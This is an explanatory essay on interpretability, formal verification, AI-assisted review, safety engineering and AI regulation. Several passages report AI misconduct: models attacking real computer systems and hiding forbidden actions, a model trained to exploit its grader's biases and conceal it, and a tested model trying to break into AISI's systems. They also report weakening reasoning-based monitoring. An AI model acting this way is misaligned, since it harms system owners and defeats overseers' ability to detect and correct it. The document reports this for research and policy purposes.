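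Tests against simpler methods have given mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with the model's own neurons, ignoring weak activations, and the features did better on every measure. But for practical jobs, the simplest alternative is often a linear probe, like those used to read the board inside Othello-GPT. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should find, so it can't replace a tool for finding the unexpected. But when developers already know what worries them, the extra effort of using a sparse autoencoder needs to be justified.

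In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, described the same team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure its progress. Nanda had led the work that completely explained how a model performs modular addition.

Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer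 systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

An earlier experiment shows what such an investigation can find. Anthropic researchers had trained a model to exploit some known biases of the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit biases it had encountered only as descriptions in its training text, for instance by adding an unrequested verse to a poem. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 questions when they removed the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, unlike someone investigating a real incident.

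Anthropic's newer tools also produce less than a full graph. The Jacobian lens, from a July 2026 paper, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each activation changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear translation per layer. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, notes that many readers took the paper as a claim that Claude is conscious, when it only drew an analogy with one theory of conscious thought. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had a version of the lens that discards the noisiest parts of the average and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The lens can show that a model is representing "Texas", but not how that concept connects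 to others, as a full graph would.

### How legible models can become

The most optimistic case comes from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI start-up, who helped to discover the puzzling neurons in InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread them. The neuron for cats and cars, for example, responds to a V shape that both share. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to between 99% and 100%. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind, whereas superposition would predict that they combine unrelated things.

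Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In Qwen3-32B, a public model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In his view, many neurons that appear to mix several jobs grew from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", where those two letters are not adjacent.

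If this is right, researchers can study a network directly, without the imperfect copy and its error nodes. But the estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. People can also easily see a common theme in a list of examples after the fact. The experiments on InceptionV1 are better evidence than the audit of Qwen because they changed the design while keeping the size and data the same.

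*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. That figure and the 90% can both be roughly right, since they measure different things. A person could identify every part of a language model without being able to explain how it produces an answer, which depends on many thousands of neurons acting together.

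The pessimistic case is that learned systems resist explanation because of how they came about. An essay in Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, compares neural networks to markets and evolution, which find what works whether or not people understand it. It quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who suggested that most features may be too rare to isolate. A feature that appears once in a billion tokens, for example, would appear only about ten times in ten billion tokens of training text, probably too few for an autoencoder to learn its direction. The essay also cites Stephen Wolfram's argument that forcing a network to be understandable would take away much of its power.

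The extra computation measured in weight-sparse models fits Wolfram's argument, though one training method can't show that every readable network must need so much. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is evidence against it, because changes meant to help the network learn also made it more readable. The low share of satisfying graphs and the unexplained fifth of Haiku's activations support the pessimists. So does a remark from Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Krakauer and colleagues, that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems able to describe the model faithfully. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that explanation methods remain far from accounting for everything these models do. Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

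Most of this evidence is against finding a complete explanation of a model, and Suzuki and Wang's theorem already makes it unlikely that such an explanation would be short. The evidence is much weaker against explanations that only need to be good enough for a particular purpose. Even the essay in Hyperdimensional says engineers will probably make these systems fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable. The decisions at DeepMind and Anthropic fit this reading, since both teams lowered their ambitions for full understanding and put more effort into practical uses.

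Developers can test whether the practical uses work. In one such test, researchers used the bracket circuit's mechanism to correctly predict a failure before they saw it, but nobody has done the same routinely for a leading model. A tool that monitors a model's activations can be judged by whether it catches misconduct that a plain probe or a reader of the model's written reasoning would miss, and by how many false alarms it raises.

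## Using AI and automatic checking to extend human review

A person who can't follow how a model reached an answer may still be able to check the answer. For many problems, checking a proposed solution takes far less work than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they can quickly check the answer 83 and 97 by multiplying. A developer can therefore leave the search to a system that nobody fully understands, as long as people or simple programs can check the result.

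### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close together always have different outputs. The conjecture was that, in this case, no two points anywhere have the same output.

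Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. From three numbers x, y and z, the map calculates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

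y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

The mathematician Terence Tao called this an "extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. But he thought a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map. A determinant built from formulas of this size could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel, while a general formula of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

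The quick check shows that the conjecture is false but not why. Tao spent most of the post explaining the reason, starting with the fact that a typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors. It can therefore be split into a linear factor and a quadratic in three ways, which give the three points with the same output. Tao still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Someone who only wants to know whether to keep trying to prove the conjecture needs just the quick check.

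A single bad answer is enough to show that an AI model can fail, however long it took to find the prompt. Showing that the model never fails requires a proof, which may be far too long for a person to read.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the proof illuminating.

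Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). At 300 lines an hour, a person would need more than 20 working years to review it. The theorem itself fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A person has to read only that line and the definitions it uses, because Lean's kernel can check the rest.

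The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits, a security company, found a bug in Lean that made a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem show up as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. One precaution is to run important proofs through several checkers written by different people. A June 2026 presentation from the Lean project lists checkers, known as kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

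### Whether the statement means what its author intended

A kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its software never lets an account go below zero, and a programmer defines the balance as deposits minus withdrawals, using Lean's natural numbers. In that number system 2 − 3 equals 0, so the balance can't be negative whatever the software does. Lean would accept a very short proof, but the proof wouldn't show that the software prevents overdrafts.

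*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem, which says that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (roughly, a closed set of limited extent) reaches its highest value somewhere in the set. If the translator leaves out "nonempty", the statement becomes false, because the empty set has no points. Programs that translate mathematics into Lean accept both versions.

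Such errors are common in the collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five collections. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a program proved that something was wrong, for example that a statement was false or that its assumptions contradicted each other. Half of those cases came from one collection, which had stated problems as axioms, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing it. Many problems appear in more than one version, so these figures don't give an error rate.

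The errors can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults, all of which were impossible to solve as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A faulty statement can also make a problem too easy. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of problem 124 from a list of Paul Erdős's open questions, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

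A correct statement can also cover less than its readers assume. The Lean presentation describes how an AI system converted zlib, a widely used file compression program, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, within a size limit. This property is important, but a program that didn't compress anything would have it too. The proof doesn't cover the Lean runtime, which compiled Lean programs depend on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that a programmer testing a verified version of zlib found a memory error in the runtime. According to an extract on the blog jmason.ie, 105 million runs found no memory errors in the program itself, but found two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

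A person can easily check whether a formal statement of Fermat's theorem matches the intended one. The same check is much harder for a property such as "the assistant never helps anyone commit fraud", because nobody has a precise definition of helping or of fraud.

### AI that finds faults

Where no formal statement exists, developers can ask AI systems to do some of the reviewing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known errors or corrections. A language model checked each problem for six kinds of mistranslation, making 552 judgements in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

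For every 100 real errors, a person would receive about 380 alarms, nearly 290 of them false. The published figures imply that the model raised an alarm in roughly 320 of the 552 judgements, so using it as a filter would have saved a person only about 40% of the work. Newer models may do better. AI did well at an easier job, deciding whether a warning from the automatic checks was a false alarm. On one collection, it cut 427 warnings to 277 without losing any that people had confirmed as real.

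### AI that writes and runs tests

AI systems can also write the tests. In December 2025, Gupta and others at Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that tests models for a behaviour a researcher describes, such as flattering a user's delusions. One language model invents situations that might bring out the behaviour, a model plays the user, and another model scores the conversations. To test Bloom, they instructed Claude models to show ten different quirks. Bloom's scores distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the best AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

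Forty conversations is a small sample, and the researchers knew which quirks they had planted. An automatic grader can also miss behaviour it should catch. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect models that cheat in tests, and compared its results with cases of cheating they had found by hand. Because the monitor could still miss some cases, they treat its counts as a minimum.

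In one case AISI describes, a test was set up wrongly and no model could pass it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. An automatic score would have recorded only a failed test, so somebody had to look at what had happened to learn about the faulty test and the break-in attempt.

### AI that labels internal features

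Interpretability researchers have the same problem of scale. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and a person labelling one a minute would need about 250 working years to finish. Researchers therefore often have a language model write the labels. To score a label, they give a model the label and some new passages, and the model predicts which passages activate the feature. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

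In 2025 Heap and others scored labels for sparse autoencoders trained on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for others trained on models of the same design with random parameters. In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

Even a random network's activations depend on the word it has just received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". The label "the word Tuesday" would then be accurate, although the network has learned nothing about days of the week. A good score shows that a label fits the passages, but to find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers still have to change it and see what happens, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "Texas".

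### A filter that still leaves too much to read

Suppose AI systems make 50,000 changes to a company's software each day, and a reviewer can read 200. If an AI filter passes on only the 2% that look most suspicious, the reviewer still receives 1,000 changes a day, five times what they can read.

The company also has to consider faults the filter misses. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 changes contain a serious fault and the filter flags 90% of those. Suppose also that the reviewer reads a random 200 of the 1,000 suspicious changes and spots 80% of the faults in them.

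| What happens to the fault | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| The filter misses it | 50 |
| The filter passes it on, but nobody reads it | 360 |
| The reviewer reads the change but misses the fault | 18 |
| The reviewer catches it | 72 |

If the company releases every change that nobody has rejected, 428 of the 500 faults reach its customers. If it holds back unread changes, the queue grows by 800 a day. Hiring four more reviewers would raise the number of faults caught to 360. Having the filter rank the changes by how suspicious they are would be cheaper. If the ranking were perfect, the first 200 changes would all be faulty, and a single reviewer would catch 160 of them.

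Neither remedy helps with the 50 faults that the filter misses. To find those, someone has to read changes that the filter has cleared, and only about one in 1,000 of these is faulty. A reviewer who spent a day reading 200 of them would have an 82% chance of finding no faults. By the 3/n rule, that result would still be consistent with more than 700 faults among the 49,000 cleared changes. Planting known faults measures the miss rate more quickly, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

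### How the checking can fail

A second AI filter may miss many of the same faults as the first, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. If the second filter missed 10% of faults independently of the first, it would reduce the 50 to 5. If it instead missed 60% of the faults that had got past the first, 30 would remain. The problem could be worse when the model that wrote the code also reviews it, because the misunderstanding that produced a fault may also make the fault look correct. Checks of a different kind, such as running the code or proving a property in Lean, are less likely to miss the same faults.

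People may also trust a filter too much. In 2023 Dratsch and others asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Having a person examine the images therefore didn't guarantee an independent opinion. Reviewers of AI-written code might behave differently, but they have little reason to stay alert if the changes a filter clears nearly always turn out fine.

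Reviewers have also relied on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### The argument for handing over decisions

Some conclude that if people can't keep up even with filters, machines should take over more of the work of government. In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) argues that people have already built systems too complex for them to manage. The US tariff schedule runs to 4,334 pages, and a single bill in Congress can exceed 1,000. Faced with so much detail, officials fall back on mental shortcuts, which produce systematic errors. Rules meant to correct those errors add more complexity, and outside consultants have the same limits as officials. Atreides concludes that governments need artificial general intelligence,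 which could add computing power as problems grow.

The premise about human limits is sound, but the examples don't all support the conclusion. Nobody has to hold all 4,334 pages in mind at once, since a shoe importer can look up the part about shoes. Atreides also cites the Colorado River, where states have allocated 15 million acre-feet of water a year although less than that flows through it. People can see the over-allocation by comparing two numbers and still disagree about who should give up water, and a system with more computing power would not settle that disagreement.

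Atreides, whose own laboratory builds systems of the kind proposed, says they would give policy advice "without directly making any governing decisions". But in the same paper, Atreides calls it absolutely critical that governments "seek and adopt the advice". If governments must adopt advice they can't evaluate, their power to decide is only formal.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to quarrel publicly over this question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show that a self-driving car drives more safely than people do, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive,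 Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. The same day, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that an Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

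The three executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. All of their companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and none of the three publicly wants AI to govern. They disagree more about how far the argument from self-driving cars extends. It works for driving because nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a crash, there are billions of miles of driving to measure, and a regulator can take a bad system off the road. Dividing a country's wealth is different because people disagree about what a good result would be, so no track record could show that a machine does it better.

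Another argument for keeping people in charge doesn't depend on how well they decide. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that a more efficient ruler would not justify giving up self-determination. On this view, people are entitled to make their own mistakes. A more practical argument is that somebody outside a system needs the power to stop it if its goals turn out to be wrong. The main objection is that human control can also do harm. For example, if an AI system makes fewer fatal errors than people do when adjusting patients' medication, insisting on a slower and less accurate human decision will lead to more deaths.

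### Where analysis turns into authority

A company can delegate analysis to a system, letting it search, rank or advise, while a person still decides what to do. It delegates authority when the system's output takes effect unless somebody steps in. Companies that start by delegating only analysis tend to end up delegating authority as well because of the volume of work.

The software filter, for example, is meant to advise the reviewer on 1,000 suspicious changes, but it also lets 49,000 others through without anyone reading them. If the company asked one person to approve all 1,000 suspicious changes in an eight-hour day, that person would have about 29 seconds for each. Officially, a person would have approved every one of them, but in most cases the filter's output would have determined the decision.

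Giving a filter that much authority may be reasonable for a change to a button's colour, which anyone can notice and undo, but it is much harder to justify for a change that could delete customers' records. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though no machine has formally taken power. A society could reach that point through many separate decisions to save time by accepting a filter's results.

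## Safety engineering and regulation without full understanding

Long before they used AI, airlines, hospitals and power companies ran systems that no single person fully understood. Safety engineers therefore have methods for finding dangers in the way parts interact, even when nobody can explain every part. Researchers have long disagreed about how much these methods can achieve.

### Normal accidents

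In the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. One of his main cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Pumps stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup water supply. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was manageable alone, but nobody had planned for the combination.

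Perrow sorted systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. Coupling is tight when each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to stop and think.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly line | Dam |
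| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear plant |

Normal accidents happen in the systems in the bottom right cell. Operators who face an unexpected interaction need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires them to follow rehearsed procedures immediately. Perrow doubted that any organisation could allow for both. Adding safety devices, such as the relief valve at Three Mile Island, may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the others.

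Researchers at Berkeley replied to Perrow by studying organisations that had avoided catastrophe under such conditions, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Neither side can easily refute the other, since an organisation with a clean record may only have been lucky. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) summarises Perrow's conclusion as a "structural inevitability", but a regulator learns little from that without knowing the accident rate, because an accident with a one-in-ten chance each year and one with a one-in-a-million chance are both inevitable eventually.

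The theory also applies to particular deployments of AI rather than to AI in general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone applying it to a deployment has to describe the interactions involved. A chatbot that drafts emails for a person to read is loosely coupled to everything else, but the same model would be tightly coupled if it traded shares automatically with other programs.

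### Leveson's hazard analysis, step by step

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that, in this view, accidents can happen even when no component has failed. The delivery company's corrected distance program is a harmless example, since both programs worked as designed and the predictions still got worse.

Leveson's method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies it to a generic version of a common kind of medical AI, a program that examines an image and suggests a diagnosis to a clinician.

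The analysts first list the losses, which are the outcomes they want to prevent. Hagiwara and colleagues chose patient harm, delayed or incorrect treatment, inaccurate diagnoses, and clinicians losing trust in the system.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. They listed five, including a clinician relying too heavily on the program, a clinician dismissing it without good reason, and unclear or inconsistent explanations.

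**Control structure.** The analysts then draw a diagram showing what each controller controls and what feedback it receives. The controllers are the clinician, the diagnosis program and the part of the program that explains its answers. They have five control actions: the program gives a diagnosis, the clinician asks for clarification, the program explains, the clinician verifies the diagnosis, and the clinician decides. Each controller acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong, as when the light at Three Mile Island misled the operators about the valve.

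**Unsafe actions.** For each control action, the analysts ask four questions. The answers below are illustrative, for the action "the clinician verifies the diagnosis".

| Question | Unsafe version |
|---|---|
| What if it doesn't happen? | The clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis without looking at the image |
| What if it happens incorrectly? | The clinician misreads the explanation and confirms a wrong diagnosis |
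| What if it happens at the wrong time? | The clinician checks after treatment has begun |
| What if it stops too soon? | The clinician reads the program's confidence score and goes no further |

Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 unsafe actions across the five control actions.

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. Hagiwara and colleagues described 22 causal scenarios. In one, the program's explanation is technically correct but doesn't fit how the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it. The remedy depends on the cause. Training may help a clinician who misunderstands the explanations, but not one who has only 30 seconds for each patient.

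None of these steps requires anyone to know how the neural network reaches its diagnosis. The analysis left out faults in the algorithm and the data, which need separate tests. Some of its results are also weak safeguards. For example, one safety constraint is that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the program, but stating this does not prevent overreliance.

The proposed remedies need testing too. Hagiwara and colleagues suggest warning the clinician when two methods of explaining the same diagnosis disagree, and they count agreement of 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as low. On 40 images of skin lesions, two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average agreement of only 0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A warning at 0.4 would therefore appear for most images, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. The paper's own example of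 a suspicious case had an agreement of 0.363, well above the average.

### What the analysis costs and whether it finds more

In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025), Foote, McClatchy and colleagues studied a highly automated system that their hospital was starting to use. The system replans a cancer patient's radiation during the visit. They identified 119 control actions and 496 unsafe versions of them. Most of the unsafe versions came from interactions between staff and the system, not from system failures. The most common causes were distraction or accidental omission, rushing and poor training. The hospital responded with steps such as staff credentials and a team meeting before each treatment. Because it introduced these steps while treatments were starting, the researchers could not measure how much they reduced errors.

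The work can become unmanageable. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues found 595 causal scenarios for another radiotherapy system. The clinical team considered 440 of them uninteresting, often because existing procedures already dealt with them, and studied 61 in detail. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours of work for a similar analysis. STPA also doesn't rate how likely or severe a scenario is, so a team has to set priorities another way.

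The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers consider how each component of a system could fail and score the risk. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system. According to their list of matched hazards, STPA found 22, including 11 that FMEA missed, and FMEA found 8 that STPA missed. (Their summary gives 9 instead of 11, apparently because two STPA hazards each matched two FMEA ones.) STPA described causes in more detail, especially faults in communication between components. Neither method found a hazard from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

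Other comparisons favour STPA somewhat. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used STPA were 12% more effective on average than those who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method to cover how a machine-learning component is developed as well as how it is used. The extended method again finds more hazards but takes more time. These studies count hazards identified on paper, so they don't show that a hospital or carmaker using STPA has fewer accidents. The eight hazards that only FMEA found are a good reason to use both methods where the stakes justify the work.

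### Designs that need less understanding

Developers can also design a system so that people have less to understand. The diagnosis program shows how, and what each choice costs.

A hospital can restrict a program that diagnoses patients from medical images, so that it receives only the image and can write only to a draft report. Staff then know that a strange output can't change a prescription. But the program also doesn't receive the patient's medical history, which might have improved its diagnosis.

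Systems with fewer connections have fewer interactions to check. Ten programs that all exchange data have 45 pairwise connections, but splitting them into two groups of five, with a single link between the groups, reduces that to 21. People may then have to transfer information between the groups themselves. Foote and colleagues traced many unsafe actions to transfers between systems from different vendors and to the manual steps these required, so removing an automatic link can replace a software hazard with a risk of human error.

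Staged release limits the damage from a fault that nobody foresaw. Suppose a hospital program harms one patient in 10,000. If 100 hospitals each use it on 100 patients a day, it will harm about one patient a day. If only one hospital uses it, the first case will take about 100 days to appear on average. But the small trial also takes much longer to reveal a rare fault, and meanwhile the other hospitals go without a program that may be better than what they have.

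A second model from another company can check the first. If each model is wrong on 10% of images, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible diagnoses, the models will disagree on 18% of images. A clinician has to resolve each disagreement, and the hospital has to pay for two models. Because different models often make the same mistakes, the second model will catch fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent.

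Finally, the hospital can let the program start only actions that staff can undo. It could draft a report, which a clinician can correct, but surgery would need a separate decision because removed tissue cannot be put back. This adds delay, which is a serious drawback when a fast-growing cancer is doing irreversible harm.

### Three proposals for regulators

Kolt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to law. They argue that regulators of complex systems act under deep uncertainty, because by the time anyone fully understands an AI system's effects, it may be too late to intervene.

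Kolt and colleagues' first proposal is to intervene early and in ways that scale. The case for a strong measure can weaken while evidence accumulates, because the measure may stop working in the meantime. Closing a border, for instance, does the most good before a disease has crossed it. Measures must also reach everyone affected. If thousands of firms use a faulty trading program, human inspectors can't visit them all, so Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may be necessary despite its risks.

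The second is adaptive institutions, which revise their rules as they learn. Kolt and colleagues prefer broad standards to detailed rules meant to cover every case in advance. Regulators then need a steady supply of current information about AI systems and have to decide what to do with it.

The third is a risk threshold that triggers action on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. Kolt and colleagues connect this to the precautionary principle, under which a company may have to show that a risky activity is safe before starting it.

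Kolt and colleagues defend early action by comparing how fast harm grows with how fast spending on safeguards grows. Suppose a fault affects 100 customers and the number doubles every week. After ten weeks it affects 102,400. If an extra safeguard costs $10,000 a week, ten weeks of it cost $100,000. The harm from waiting grows exponentially, while spending on the safeguard grows linearly. This argument applies only to harm that spreads, so they treat the number and kind of connections between systems as central to deciding whether to act early. They expect an AI system in a closed setting to pose less severe risks.

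### The case against risk categories

Many AI rules sort systems into categories such as high and low risk and attach duties to each. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this is linear thinking because it assumes that regulators can list the harms in advance, that causes lead to effects in stable ways, and that companies will change their behaviour only to comply. Paz argues that companies will also redesign or relabel products to fit a lighter category, or pass the risk to their customers, so that compliance rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz recommends that regulators map the people, incentives and feedback loops around a system, test rules in simulations, and treat each rule as an experiment to revise.

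The point about relabelling is plausible, and regulators in other fields know the problem well. But Paz argues from the general behaviour of complex systems, not from measurements showing that harm moved elsewhere. Without such measurements the claim is hard to test, because a fall in reported harm could mean either that a rule worked or that it hid the problem. Paz also goes too far in claiming that better risk assessment can't fix the approach. Risk categories can account for connections, for example by treating a diagnosis program differently when it can order treatment by itself.

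### How existing laws compare

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, with its duties phased in. Its definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, rights or society. Kolt and colleagues say this definition largely ignores unpredictable and cascading risks. The criticism is only half right, because the definition adopted in 2024 also refers to harm "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which describes how a defect in one model can spread to the products built on it. The word "foreseeable" is a bigger problem for unpredictable risks, though a regulator may be able to foresee that a defect would spread without knowing what the defect will be.

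The Act does better on adaptation. The statute is hard to amend, but officials can update some provisions through secondary legislation, technical standards and a code of practice. Kolt and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify what evidence would move a system on or off the high-risk list, and they count this as useful flexibility.

Three US states have passed laws for developers of the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, compares them. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state has already opened registration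 for them. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The reporting deadlines differ a great deal in how well they fit the proposal for early action. If the harm from an incident doubled every day, it would grow eightfold in 72 hours and about 33,000-fold in 15 days. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But all these deadlines start after something has gone wrong, and a report prevents further harm only if an official can understand it and act. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

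The revenue threshold is clear and spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it is a poor measure of connectedness. A developer that gives its model away may earn little even though thousands of products depend on it. The threshold also gives companies a reason to keep their reported revenue below it, as Paz would predict.

Illinois's audits could catch problems before they cause an incident, and an outside auditor has less reason than the developer to overlook them. But annual audits are infrequent for companies that release several models a year, and a model released just after one audit could be in use for most of a year before the next.

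### Testing whether decision-makers understand

None of these rules shows whether the person who approves a release understands what they are approving. Developers increasingly support such decisions with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing a good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system, but an AI system can now write a convincing one that no person has thought through.

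*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing how well the decision-maker understands the decision. They have to understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences if it is wrong, and why this is the right decision to be making. They should be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict the effect of a change, challenge it and say how it might need revising. Tests include defending the safety case without help from AI and finding the flaw in a plausible but faulty argument written by an AI system.

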